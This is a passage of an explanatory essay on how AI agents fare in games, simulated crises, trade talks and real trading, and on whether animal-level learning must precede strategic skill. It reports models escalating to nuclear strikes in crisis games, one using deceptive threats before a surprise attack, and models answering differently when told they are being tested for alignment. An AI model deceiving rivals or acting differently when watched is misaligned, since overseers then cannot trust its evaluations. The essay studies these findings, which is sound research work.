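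Agents often didn't test their whole program before submitting it. In Freeciv, where a full game can take hours, GPT-5.6-sol typically ran no fresh full-length test of its final version. Agents in CivBench similarly failed to watch their rivals. In both cases, they worked on details and skipped the check that would have shown whether they were winning. In a separate experiment with a smaller game, giving Claude Fable 5 new test cases partway through improved its final program in all nine completed comparisons, but the same change had no clear effect on two other models.

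### How far the programs' strength extends

Huang and Xiao's programs played only against StarCraft II's built-in opponents, which follow fixed scripts. A coding agent can play these opponents repeatedly until it finds a weakness, so the results don't show that the programs could beat good players. AlphaStar, by contrast, reached the game's highest league against people.

StarCraft: Brood War, an older game in the series, has tougher opponents because enthusiasts have spent years writing programs to play it. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave models one hour to write a program to compete with them. GPT-6 Astra wrote the best programs of any model, but they won only 7% of their games against the three strongest human-written ones. An hour is a severe limit, but in Huang and Xiao's study GPT-6 Astra needed less than that to win most of its games at StarCraft II's strongest fair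 level, so the quality of the opponents probably matters a great deal.

Programs also did best in the conditions their agents had developed them for. GPT-6 Astra's best program against the cheating opponent won 59 of 60 games across all ten StarCraft II levels. But the programs GPT-6 Astra had developed for the strongest fair level won at most one of six games against the cheating opponent.

In Freeciv, the three programs that had won every one-against-one game then played under seven other conditions. They won 221 of the 300 games that reached a result (74%). Their results worsened mainly when a second opponent joined the game. A program written to face one opponent has not had to choose which rival to attack first or how many troops to keep at home during that attack, and it has not needed a way to form alliances. This weakness is more serious for contests between groups than the few lost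 games suggest.

### What the two routes test

An agent that plays directly gets one attempt at each game. It has to decide what deserves its attention and change its plans when something unexpected happens, and the CivBench agents did both badly. An agent that writes a program to play can lose a practice game, find out why and try again. Its success shows that it can investigate an unfamiliar system and turn what it learns into reliable rules. The finished program runs the same checks every turn, but it can't respond to a danger that its code doesn't cover.

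The same model can perform very differently depending on how it controls the game. In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow had models play Brood War directly against one another. GPT-6 Astra won all 18 of its games at its highest setting, but Swerdlow judged that no model played above beginner level. OpenAI's agents often split the work between separate copies for the economy, production and the army. These copies communicated so little that the one in charge of the army sent each new unit to attack alone while the others were trying to build a larger force. Direct play is harder in Brood War than in Civilization because Brood War doesn't pause while a model thinks.

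An agent can also combine the two approaches. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra won a notoriously difficult dungeon game on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. It had written its own harness, in which code handled the tedious parts and files served as its memory, while the model still made decisions during play. In a game like Civilization, the code could check every rival's progress each turn, and the model could decide how to respond. NetHack has no competing empires, so this win doesn't show how well the combination would handle them.

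## Contests between real organisations and states

Unlike the games Diplomacy and Civilization, wars, markets and elections don't guarantee fixed rules, a list of legal moves, a clear way to win or unlimited restarts. To get closer to such contests, researchers have put AI agents into simulated crises and trade talks, and sometimes given them real money. The agents can play the simulations competently, but most of those that traded with real money lost money.

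### A trade dispute between two coalitions

Suppose two coalitions, each of three countries, have a trade dispute. The northern coalition makes machinery and the southern one mines cobalt, and each threatens to tax the other's exports.

Unlike players in a game, organisations and states can change the rules during a contest. A northern parliament might refuse to ratify the deal its negotiators have just signed, and a southern country might change sides. There is also no complete list of possible moves. The south could raise a tariff, slow down customs inspections, pay its own factories to build machines, or offer a naval base to a country that had no part in the dispute. A northern team that had prepared only for tariffs would have no response ready for the other moves.

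The two sides would also have trouble saying who had won. Suppose a deal improves a country's growth score by 4 points and worsens its inflation score by 3. A minister who weights growth at 60% and inflation at 40% counts this as a gain of 1.2 points, while a colleague who reverses the weights counts it as a loss of 0.2.

The dispute also happens only once. If northern factories find another source of cobalt during long talks, they may never buy from the south again, and the south can't rerun the year to find out whether a softer opening would have kept them as customers.

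### TradeWar: the same dispute with rules added

*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates a trade dispute with automatically enforced rules and a fixed scoring formula, which a real dispute lacks. Six countries trade for five years, in quarterly steps, and negotiate once a year. Agents talk in ordinary language, but a deal takes effect only if it sets a tariff or a share of trade, and the software rejects terms that break the rules. Even a valid deal may deliver less than agreed. If two importers with equal priority have each secured 50 units of cobalt and the exporter can supply only 60, each receives 30. The final score combines growth, inflation, unemployment, the trade balance and progress towards supply targets, with fixed weights.

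In each game, one kind of agent ran three countries and another kind ran the other three, but each country pursued its own score rather than a coalition's. No people took part. The language-model agents all used GPT-4o-mini, a small model now well out of date. PromptLLM reasoned step by step, and MemoryLLM also remembered earlier talks within the same game. The researchers' own agent, TACTIC, kept a profile of each partner and checked what its past deals had delivered.

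| Agent | Agreement rate | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 15% | 38.4 |
| Fixed rules | 35% | 46.9 |
| PromptLLM | 75% | 57.1 |
| MemoryLLM | 80% | 60.2 |
| TACTIC | 85% | 68.8 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that an agent's agreement rate is a poor guide to the value of its deals. This overstates their results, because both measures rank the agents in the same order. But the agreement rate does not fully reflect the value of the deals, since TACTIC agreed only slightly more often than MemoryLLM and scored 8.6 points higher.

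These scores measure skill, because a higher score means better play under the rules, but only relative to fairly weak programs. The researchers also designed both the game and TACTIC, and they acknowledge that TACTIC may not do as well in other kinds of negotiation. TACTIC also needed repetition. Over 20 games in a row, each covering five years of trade policy and together covering a century, its score rose from 58.2 to 73.2, while a version with no memory of earlier games reached only 65.2.

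### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, 21 games in all. On every turn, both leaders announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announcement. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a lead of five points won outright. Some scenarios also had a deadline, at which the side that was ahead won. The table shows each model's wins against the other two.

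| Model | No deadline | Deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 |

The totals are weak evidence about which model plays best, because a player no better than its opponents would win at least eight of 12 games about one time in five. The evidence that deadlines matter is stronger. GPT-5.2 held back and lost every game without a deadline, but escalated sharply and won three-quarters of the games with one. If deadlines made no difference, a split that lopsided would occur only about 3% of the time, although the deadline games also used different scenarios.

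At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Payne finds this alarming, but the rules encouraged it. Players who held back lost territory, and a player could win with a nuclear strike on the last turn. The rules for winning also ignored the deaths and the aftermath, which a real leader would have to face.

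Some of the play looked skilful. In one game, GPT-5.2 repeatedly made threats and then acted with restraint, so Gemini predicted a conventional attack on turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead ordered a large nuclear campaign, which the simulation's random accidents turned into all-out war. Payne says GPT-5.2 exploited its own reputation, but that it may not have done so deliberately.

The win rates therefore measure skill at one game against two other models, with no human result for comparison. The figures on nuclear weapons describe only the models' behaviour. Older models had behaved similarly. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an earlier 14-day simulation, with 27 preset actions, in which all five models tended to escalate.

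Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, reduced the problem to two choices, attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. Four models played 320 games. When two players didn't know how long the game would last, 65% of games ended in war. Letting them exchange messages lowered this to 42.5%, while telling them there would be exactly ten rounds raised it to 100%. Theory predicts the last result. Nobody can retaliate after round ten, so players have no reason to hold back in that round, and therefore none in round nine, and so on back to the start.

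With three players, 81.3% of games ended in war. Chupilkin connects this with the theory that a world with several great powers is less stable than one with two, but much of the increase may come simply from having another player who could attack. If two players have the same independent chance of attacking and 65% of their games end in war, adding a third such player raises the figure to about 79%. The models' training data probably also included the theories that their behaviour appears to confirm. Chupilkin doesn't claim that the results apply to states, and the experiment measured how the models behaved rather than how well they played.

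### Comparisons with people

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. Three OpenAI models, the newest of them GPT-4o, then simulated whole teams in the same scenario, but the experts and the models never played against each other.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. For GPT-4 the number was ten, and for GPT-4o it was nine. The oldest model was thus the closest to the experts by this count, but it was also the most likely of the three to fire on Chinese vessels. The assigned personalities hardly changed the models' choices, so teams of pacifists behaved much like teams of "aggressive sociopaths". The researchers designed the scenario to have no best answer, so agreement with the experts isn't a measure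 of skill.

Two years later, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison between six newer models and groups of students, using four training exercises on subjects such as Taiwan and the Arctic. The models chose the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of decisions in the first round, but only 16% to 33% in the second. Each decision offered three to six options, so random guessing would match the students 17% to 33% of the time, about as often as the models did in the second round.

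The students had discussed the first round's results before they chose again, which may explain some of the drop. They weren't experts. This experiment also compared only behaviour, and nobody judged whether the students' choices were better than the models'.

### Small changes to the question

A government taking advice from a model would want to know whether it would get the same advice if it asked again. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 nuclear policy scenarios. They varied the country the model was advising and some of the wording, and asked every version five times.

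In the scenarios about escalation, a model made the same choice all five times on only 43% of prompts. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers were a nuclear threat or strike. Seven of the eight models chose these most often when advising North Korea. Unpredictability can be useful against an opponent, as it was for the mouse with two exits, but only if the probabilities are right. There is no particular reason to expect the right probabilities from a model that changes its answer by accident. The scenarios had no opponents and no correct answers, so they can't show whether any of the advice was good.

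A single sentence in the prompt can also change a model's judgement. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (September 2026), Chupilkin asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100, under 32 combinations of costs and benefits. The average answer was 20.7. When the prompt began with a statement that this was a test of the models' alignment with human values, every model's average fell, and the overall average dropped to 7.3.

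The sentence also changed which factor most affected the models' answers. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect for 17 models, while civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12 models when it was included. The experiment suggests that a model's behaviour in an obvious test may be a poor guide to its behaviour in use, though it doesn't establish that any model was hiding its real preferences.

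### Contests with money at stake

Markets have a clearer score than wars and provide real opponents. In February and March 2026, 3,505 language-model agents spent 21 days trading memecoins, a highly speculative kind of cryptocurrency, with their owners' money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), from the laboratory that built the platform, reports that only 16.2% of accounts made a profit and that the median account lost about half its value.

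Each purchase or sale cost 2.3%, so an agent that bought a token and sold it at the same price lost about 4.5%. The agents also tended to make the same trades, and 1,544 of them bought the same token within an hour. They all ran the same model, which may be one reason they traded alike.

The laboratory's second group of agents traded mostly pretend money at live prices. Over four days in August, the agents made a profit on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a matched sample of human traders. Over a week, 15% of the agents and 53% of the people were in profit.

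Better-known models have had trouble too. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes Alpha Arena, which ran four two-week contests and gave each of eight leading models $10,000 per contest to trade US technology shares. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and together the models lost about a third of their capital.

Even a profit may not indicate skill. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six small and mid-sized models on replays of three periods in the US stock market. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed finished 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. Most of the returns came from holding certain kinds of shares as they rose or fell. None of the 91 runs showed significant skill at picking stocks.

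Replaying history is the obvious substitute for a game's unlimited restarts, but a replay can include information that was not yet available at the time. Wang tested a simple rule for trading on company news. When the replay matched headlines to prices by date, the rule appeared to earn 0.32% per trade, because some of the headlines had come out after the market closed. With the correct timing, the rule lost 0.07%.

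Agents have done better at private bargaining. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents represented 69 of the company's employees in a market for the employees' belongings. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking the employees for approval, and the employees then exchanged the goods. In parallel markets, Anthropic gave some employees its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, and others its smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12.

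People rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had represented them, so those with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference, although a similar instruction had raised win rates in *Cooperate to Compete*. The results measure skill, but the markets with both models were simulations, and all the agents were versions of Claude. The setting was also friendly, with no teams and nobody trying to put a competitor out of business.

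### Does skill in simulations carry over?

Skill in simulations may carry over to real contests, because an agent would use the same reasoning and knowledge in a ministry as in a simulation to work out what a rival wants, remember how earlier crises unfolded and write a persuasive offer. Anthropic's market provides some support, because the stronger general-purpose model also got better prices for things that people owned, negotiating in free conversation without a list of permitted offers.

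An AI can also act as an adviser to a government and rely on that government's authority, ports and army, so it doesn't need its own. Jensen and colleagues point out that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a model could still influence the options those people consider.

The first objection to expecting AI to win these contests is that a real opponent can make moves nobody foresaw. Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, tested this on a very small scale, with simple programs that wrote plans for imaginary military operations. One side's plans won 92% of simulated battles when the opponent had a single random reply, and 82% when the opponent could pick the best of eight. All eight replies came from the same small set of possible actions, but a real enemy can act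 outside that set. The result supports the objection but doesn't show how large the problem would be in a war.

Real contests also offer few chances to learn. TACTIC improved over a simulated century, but a government cannot wait that long. After one trade dispute, neither the AI nor the officials who used it could easily tell whether the outcome came from good judgement or luck, because two runs of the same trading agent can differ so much by chance.

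Legitimacy and physical capacity limit what a good plan can achieve. A signed agreement or an order takes effect automatically in a simulation, but in a state, ministers, soldiers and voters have to go along with it, and they may refuse if it came from a machine. None of these experiments tested whether people would comply. TradeWar provides some evidence on capacity. When the researchers halved the energy exporter's output, better negotiation reduced the loss but couldn't replace the missing energy. TACTIC's score fell by 25% and PromptLLM's by 42%.

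These last two objections are strongest against an AI that tries to win on its own, and much weaker against one that advises a government or company that already has authority and resources. Surprise and lack of practice affect an AI adviser too, but they also affect human strategists, who fight each war only once, so the question is whether a model copes with them better than the people it would advise. The comparisons with experts and students didn't measure whose decisions were better, and the crisis and trade games that had winners had no human players. Barton and colleagues compared agents with people on a clear score, and the people did better, but most of the agents ran on Qwen3.7-plus rather than the strongest models available.

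## Whether animal-level learning has to come first

Language models can bargain over tariffs and play out nuclear crises, yet no AI system can do everything a rat can. Many researchers expected that engineers would have to build intelligence from the animal level up and add language and strategy last. If they were right, today's models lack a foundation and may negotiate poorly when a contest becomes unfamiliar. Otherwise, a system could learn to win strategic contests without ever matching a rat.

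### The argument from evolutionary time

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued for starting with animal-level abilities in a 1991 paper, *Intelligence without Representation*. He dated the first vertebrates to about 550 million years ago, humans in roughly their present form to about 2.5 million years ago, and writing to less than 5,000 years ago. He concluded from this timing that language, reasoning and expert knowledge must be fairly simple once a creature can move around, sense its surroundings and survive. He therefore built insect-like robots instead of programs that reasoned.

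Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had made a similar argument in 1988. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) quotes his description of abstract thought as "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". He thought it worked only because much older, mostly unconscious knowledge of sensing and moving supported it. A hundred thousand years is 0.02% of the 500 million years of animal evolution.

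The argument combines two claims, that perception and movement are harder to engineer than reasoning and that reasoning can't work without them. One could be true and the other false. How long evolution took to produce an ability is weak evidence for either claim, since an ability may appear late only because it wouldn't have helped animals survive and reproduce earlier.

In *Rise of the Robots* (*Scientific American*, 2008), Moravec points out that human brains are terrible at arithmetic because it did nothing for our ancestors' survival. People spend minutes and use billions of neurons on a sum that a few hundred neurons, wired for the job, could do in milliseconds. A pocket calculator does the same sum easily without any animal skills.

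### Cats, squirrels and a missing ingredient

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in February 2023 that AI would have to reach the level of cats and dogs before the human level, and that it was nowhere near doing so. A year later he said that a cat could remember, understand the physical world and plan complex actions, and that it reasoned much better than the largest language models. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) quotes both statements.

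Richard Sutton, whose 1990 program practised a maze by simulating moves, said in Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton* that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. He called language "a small veneer on the surface". For Sutton, intelligence means achieving goals by trying things and seeing what happens, which squirrels and people both do.

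Patel objected that no squirrel can make a semiconductor. He also described the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on how people in the Arctic learn to hunt seals. The hunt has too many steps for one person to work out, so each generation has to start by imitating its elders. Sutton agreed, but regarded imitation as a small addition to trial and error. But a small addition to the learning mechanism can have large effects, since a hunter who could learn only as squirrels do would have to rediscover every step alone.

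The 2016 forum post *Deepmind Plans for Rat-Level AI* used the animal-first view to argue that if AI went from less than a worm to a mammal that solves puzzles within a couple of years, that would be a form of proof that general intelligence needs no "mysterious ingredient". One commenter was sceptical because DeepMind's successes had come in games that a computer could simulate perfectly, while real problems offer limited data. Another pointed out that the internet held billions of hours of video and libraries of text. Developers later relied heavily on that text, but to build language models rather than rat-level AI.

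Even a true rat-level AI would have proved less than the post suggested. It would have shown that a rat's abilities need no unknown ingredient, but extending this to people requires assuming that a human mind is a larger version of a rat's. The absence of such an AI doesn't prove that an unknown ingredient is needed, since few laboratories have made a whole artificial rat their main goal.

### Moravec's timetable for robots

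Moravec turned the animal-first view into a timetable based on computing power. He started with the retina, whose circuits detect edges and movement about 10 million times a second. Efficient software needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about 1,000 million instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as those circuits:

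1,000 × 75,000 = 75 million MIPS

He rounded this up to 100 million, and described four generations of robots in Scientific American.

| Comparable animal | Computing power (MIPS) | New ability |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 20,000 | Does simple chores by following a program |
| Mouse | 100,000 | Improves through rewards and penalties |
| Monkey | 5 million | Rehearses actions in simulations of objects and people |
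| Human | 100 million | Reasons abstractly and generalises |

Moravec expected the lizard stage by 2010 and the human stage by 2040. He gave no dates there for the two stages in between, but his figures allow a rough estimate of the time from mouse to human. That step requires 1,000 times the computing power, or about ten doublings. These would take ten years at the pace he reported for the 1990s (one doubling a year) and 20 years at the pace before 1980 (one every two years).

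These estimates were rough. Moravec (2004) recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in the 1970s he thought a brain's work required about a trillion operations a second, and that an Apollo-scale project could provide that much computing power within ten years. By the mid-1980s he had raised his estimate to 10 trillion, and he later raised it to 100 trillion.

In 2010, the first deadline, nobody could buy a person-sized robot that dusted, delivered packages and took out the rubbish. But the computing power did arrive. A single high-end graphics processor now performs around 1,000 trillion simple operations a second, ten times Moravec's final estimate for a human brain, although these operations are not equivalent to the instructions he counted.

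Moravec wrote in 2008 that it would count against his view if computers matched the whole brain in power and robots still lacked some animal skills. Researchers would then have to look for an ability that brains have and computers lack. Even if robots still can't learn an unfamiliar maze from the inside, as mice do, that could be because his estimate of the brain's computing power is too low or because the right software takes longer to write. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec had observed that AI tends to improve as fast as researchers get better hardware. Since then, this has been truer of language models than of household robots.

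### The embodied Turing test

Zador and colleagues, a group of 27 researchers that included LeCun, proposed to measure progress towards animal-level AI directly with an embodied Turing test. In Alan Turing's test, a machine passes if a judge can't distinguish its conversation from a person's. The embodied version instead requires an artificial animal to behave indistinguishably from a living one. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, for example, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees.

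They suggested starting with worms and moving on through flies, fish and rodents to primates. Researchers have many recordings of these animals' movements and brain activity, which could guide the design and help judge the results. They thought most of the work on general AI was in matching animals' perception and movement, and that the step from there to human level would be considerably smaller. No system was close to passing in 2023. The virtual rat of 2024, trained on recordings of real rats, followed much the same plan for movement but didn't attempt a rat's other behavior.

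Zador and colleagues' strongest reason for wanting such a test is that animals cope with situations they have never met. A self-driving car may not recognise the danger of a crate falling from a truck unless it has seen examples, and it may treat an empty plastic bag as an obstacle it must avoid. They say such mistakes happen because the car lacks the understanding of physical things that animals get from evolution and experience.

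The test is a flawed measure of ability because it rewards behaving like an animal. The agent that Han and colleagues trained to evade a robot reached its goal almost as often as the mice did, but it would fail the test immediately because it never waited or followed the walls. A machine that foraged better than any squirrel would fail too. Passing would also leave untested the largest claim, that an artificial rodent could become a negotiator with little further work.

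### What neuron counts can show

The idea that the last step is small gets some support from the size of brains. A rat has roughly 200 million neurons and a person roughly 86 billion:

86,000 million / 200 million = 430

Going from a rat's neuron count to a human's takes fewer than nine doublings. If a human brain were a rat brain with more of everything, a company that had built an artificial rat could reach human size mainly by spending more money. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, note that artificial networks with a given architecture improve as they gain connections. But the ratio of neuron counts can't show whether rats and people share an architecture in the relevant sense. A higher count also doesn't guarantee more intelligence. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, most of them in the cerebellum, a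 region at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement.

LeCun's figures for cats allow a more direct test of whether size is enough. He gave a cat 800 million neurons with 2,000 connections each, or 1.6 trillion in all, and compared these connections with a language model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. GPT-4 reportedly had eight networks with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all, slightly more than the cat's total. If rat neurons also have 2,000 connections each, a rat has about 400 billion, less than a quarter of GPT-4's total. So if size were enough, GPT-4 should have learned at least as well as a rat. LeCun concluded that something conceptually big was missing.

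The comparison is too crude to establish that. Language Log points out that a connection in a brain is much more complicated than a parameter, which would make the animals' brains effectively larger than the count implies. Several of the blog's readers replied that much of a cat's brain handles its body and senses, which would leave less of it for reasoning. These objections have opposite effects on the comparison, and nobody knows how much weight to give either. Still, the count makes it unlikely that language models fail at rat-like tasks only because they are too small.

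### Ghosts instead of animals

In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), a response to Sutton's interview, OpenAI founding member Andrej Karpathy questioned whether animals are the right model. He pointed out that animals don't learn from scratch. A zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth, which it couldn't do if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement-learning agent does. Evolution has already provided most of this ability, and what looks like learning in a young animal is often just the brain maturing.

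AI developers can't rerun evolution, but they can train a network on text from the internet. Karpathy calls this "our crappy evolution", because it gives the network a useful starting point before reinforcement learning begins. He describes the result as less like an animal than a "ghost", an imperfect copy of humanity assembled from its documents. He thinks developers may gradually make these ghosts more like animals, or the two may always differ, as planes and birds do. He admits to considerable uncertainty.

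This account explains how bargaining could come before maze learning. People have written a great deal about treaties, betrayals and haggling, but very little about how they find their way through a dark corridor. The experiments fit this pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as educated beginners in *Cooperate to Compete*, while o1-mini found nothing in the mouse labyrinth until it received its coordinates. This comparison is loose because the two models are more than a year apart. The best models did well on CheeseBench's rodent tests, but these were in text and usually came with a map.

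Zador and colleagues also compare AI with flight, but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that the pioneers of aviation studied birds and that some engineers still do, contrary to the saying that engineers don't study birds to build better planes. Modern planes aren't meant to fly as birds do, but they say anyone who wanted a machine to fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch should study birds closely. The two sides therefore differ partly about the goal. An AI that advises a trade minister doesn't need that kind of physical skill, but a robot that has to keep a port running during a blockade might.

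### Borrowed knowledge and live learning

Sutton's reply is that language models have the results of human learning without the ability to learn. In the interview with Patel, he argued that they imitate people, who have a model of the world, and so predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. He said unexpected events don't surprise them in any sense that matters, because they don't change in response. Patel answered that models do change course within a single problem, for instance when they find an error in a proof and start again. He added that models could start from text and then learn from experience. By the time of the interview, models trained partly in this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

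Sutton didn't think mathematics settled whether animal-level learning has to come first. A mathematician can calculate what follows from an assumption, but learning how the physical world or a rival behaves requires observation. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about the company he founded with his former student, Sutton argues that the world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains so many other agents. Any model of it is a rough approximation that has to keep changing as circumstances do. He says he couldn't have learned from artificial training data what the investors in the room were thinking.

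Karpathy accepts part of this criticism. In an October 2025 interview quoted in *Andrej Karpathy* (Willison, 2025), he complained that you can't tell an agent something and expect it to remember, and predicted that fixing this and other weaknesses would take about a decade. But in his essay, he also points to learning that doesn't alter the network. A model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, and it can keep files of notes to read later.

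Results from 2026 suggest that this second kind of learning can achieve a lot. When GPT-6 Astra wrote programs to play StarCraft, it used practice games to find and fix their faults. The finished programs kept those improvements, but the model itself retained nothing it had learned when it started its next task.

How much this matters depends on what an agent needs to learn. It can record in one sentence that Germany broke a promise in the spring, and any later copy of the model can use the note. It would struggle to write down a skill that depends on thousands of small corrections, such as recognizing from the timing of a rival's offers that a deal is about to collapse. The developer could later train the model on that experience, but in a fast contest the rival may have changed its habits by then.

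### Competition between groups as the source of intelligence

Some evolutionary theorists would dispute Sutton's view of what separates people from squirrels. In 1976 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposed that primates owe their intelligence mainly to the demands of living with one another. The biologist Richard Alexander later proposed that competition between groups was the main force. On this theory, strategic contests did much to create general intelligence.

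Flinn, Geary and Ward (2005) argue in *Ecological dominance, social competition, and coalitionary arms races* that as early humans got better at finding food and defending themselves, their survival depended less on hunger, climate and predators and more on other people. Eventually humans became, in Alexander's phrase, "their own principal hostile force of nature". Those who formed the best alliances won, and to form them they had to predict what friends and rivals would do.

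Such competition has no natural stopping point, because success depends on being cleverer than the rivals. By contrast, a fruit picker who already finds all the fruit gains nothing from further skill. The formula for group contests, X / (X + Y), illustrates the continuing benefit of skill in competition if X and Y now stand for the groups' skill. When both groups have a skill of 10, a group that improves by 10% raises its chance of winning from 50% to 52.4%. A 10% improvement has the same effect when both have a skill of 100. Self-play keeps improving an agent for a similar reason.

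The theory had to explain why this happened only to humans. Early humans probably didn't live in larger groups than other apes, so group size couldn't be the reason. Alexander argued that outside pressures limit arms races in other species. A male guppy with a brighter tail, for example, attracts more mates but also more predators. Cleverer alliances had no such drawback, because they also helped people deal with predators and hunger. Flinn and colleagues describe the theory as easy to disprove, since it fails if any of its main parts is wrong.

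Rival theories of how human intelligence evolved give the main role to tools, hunting, difficult foods or an unstable climate. In *The Cognitive Niche*, Pinker (2010) argues that know-how, cooperation and language evolved together, each making the others more valuable. For example, someone who knows how to make a trap can trade that knowledge and still keep it.

### Evidence from brain size

Human brains tripled in size over about four million years. Researchers usually test these theories by looking for what correlates with larger brains, and the results conflict. *Collective action and the collaborative brain* describes the support for ecological causes as relatively weak, with climate and parasites much less important than population density. In Khan's *The evolution of human intelligence*, Geary likewise says that brain size increased most where populations were larger, which would have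 made social competition more intense.

Comparisons between living species are less favourable to the social theory. *Why big brains?* (Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara, 2021) found that brain size in primates was consistently associated with diet, with some evidence for social life as well. In carnivores, home range size stood out. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging challenges in primates* reports that brain size was clearly related to the distance a species travels each day, a rough measure of how hard it is to find food. Population density generally had a weaker effect, but its effect was about as strong as that of travel distance in one region at the front of the brain.

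These associations don't show what caused what. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles point out that a species may have evolved a large brain for some other reason and then used it to live in larger groups. The measures also overlap. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* explains that group size reflects ecological as well as social demands, because large groups face more competition and have to range further.

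In *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, González-Forero (2024) tried to identify what caused human brain size to evolve, using a mathematical model. Its simulated individuals use their skills to get energy alone, with a partner, against another individual, or in a pair against another pair. Brains of human size evolved when most challenges came from the environment and learning continued to bring benefits throughout life, perhaps because people could draw on others' accumulated knowledge. The mix that produced modern humans in the model was 60% solitary challenges, 30% cooperative ones and only 10% competition between groups.

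Arms races in the model enlarged brains, but the energy those brains needed prevented them from stabilising at human size. Cooperation made brains smaller, because an individual could rely on a partner's brain instead of growing a large one. Natural selection in the model favoured fertility, and large brains evolved as a by-product.

The result is evidence against competition as the main cause of brain growth, but the model tests only a simple form of Alexander's theory. In it, two pairs compete for energy without negotiating, deceiving each other or changing sides. The model also predicts brain size rather than intelligence. Competition between groups remains a plausible contributor to human intelligence, but the evidence for it is weaker than its advocates suggest.

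If accumulated knowledge was crucial, the finding also supports Karpathy's side of the argument. People would owe much of their advantage over other apes to what earlier generations had worked out, and training on the written record would give a machine a large part of that advantage directly.

### Which predictions have held

Brooks and Moravec were right that perception and movement would be harder to engineer than reasoning. Models reached gold-medal standard in mathematics while robots still lacked the everyday competence of a small mammal. But their prediction that animal-level abilities would come first has held up poorly. Moravec expected robots to learn like a mouse before they began, at the monkey stage, to model people's goals and beliefs. No machine has completed the mouse stage, yet language models now model goals and beliefs well enough to match novices in a game of alliances.

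LeCun's prediction that cat-level AI must precede human-level AI is still open, because it concerns human-level AI as a whole. A system that could do every kind of human work about as well as people, but couldn't learn the layout of a new building as fast as a cat, would refute it. Such a system wouldn't count as AGI under Hassabis's stricter standard, which includes every human cognitive ability, so under that standard the prediction would be true almost by definition.

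The animal-first view also implies that systems built without animal-level learning will do poorly in unfamiliar situations. The evidence partly supports this. A small model that had learned to judge Freeciv positions was much less accurate under different rules, and GPT-6 Astra's programs did worse when a second opponent joined the game. But coding agents also learned by experiment to beat opponents for which they had no example code. They learned far more flexibly than the game-playing programs that Zador and colleagues had in mind.

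Karpathy's view implies that models will be strongest where human writing is richest and weakest where people rarely put their knowledge into words. Most of the evidence fits, including a failure that Karpathy described to Patel in the interview Willison quotes. Coding agents kept misunderstanding his unusual program because they remembered the typical way of writing such code. In a strategic contest, the same tendency could lead a model to prepare for the standard opening while its rival tries something new.

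If Alexander was right, training against other agents should produce broad intelligence as well as skill at one game. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar played for the equivalent of many lifetimes and remained specialists, so competition alone isn't enough. But those games had fixed rules and a fixed set of moves, whereas human rivals could invent a weapon, a custom or a new kind of alliance. Self-play in text games has improved language models' reasoning, which slightly supports the theory. Those models had already learned from human writing, though, so this doesn't show that competition could have produced their intelligence without that writing.

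## Tests that would show general strategic ability

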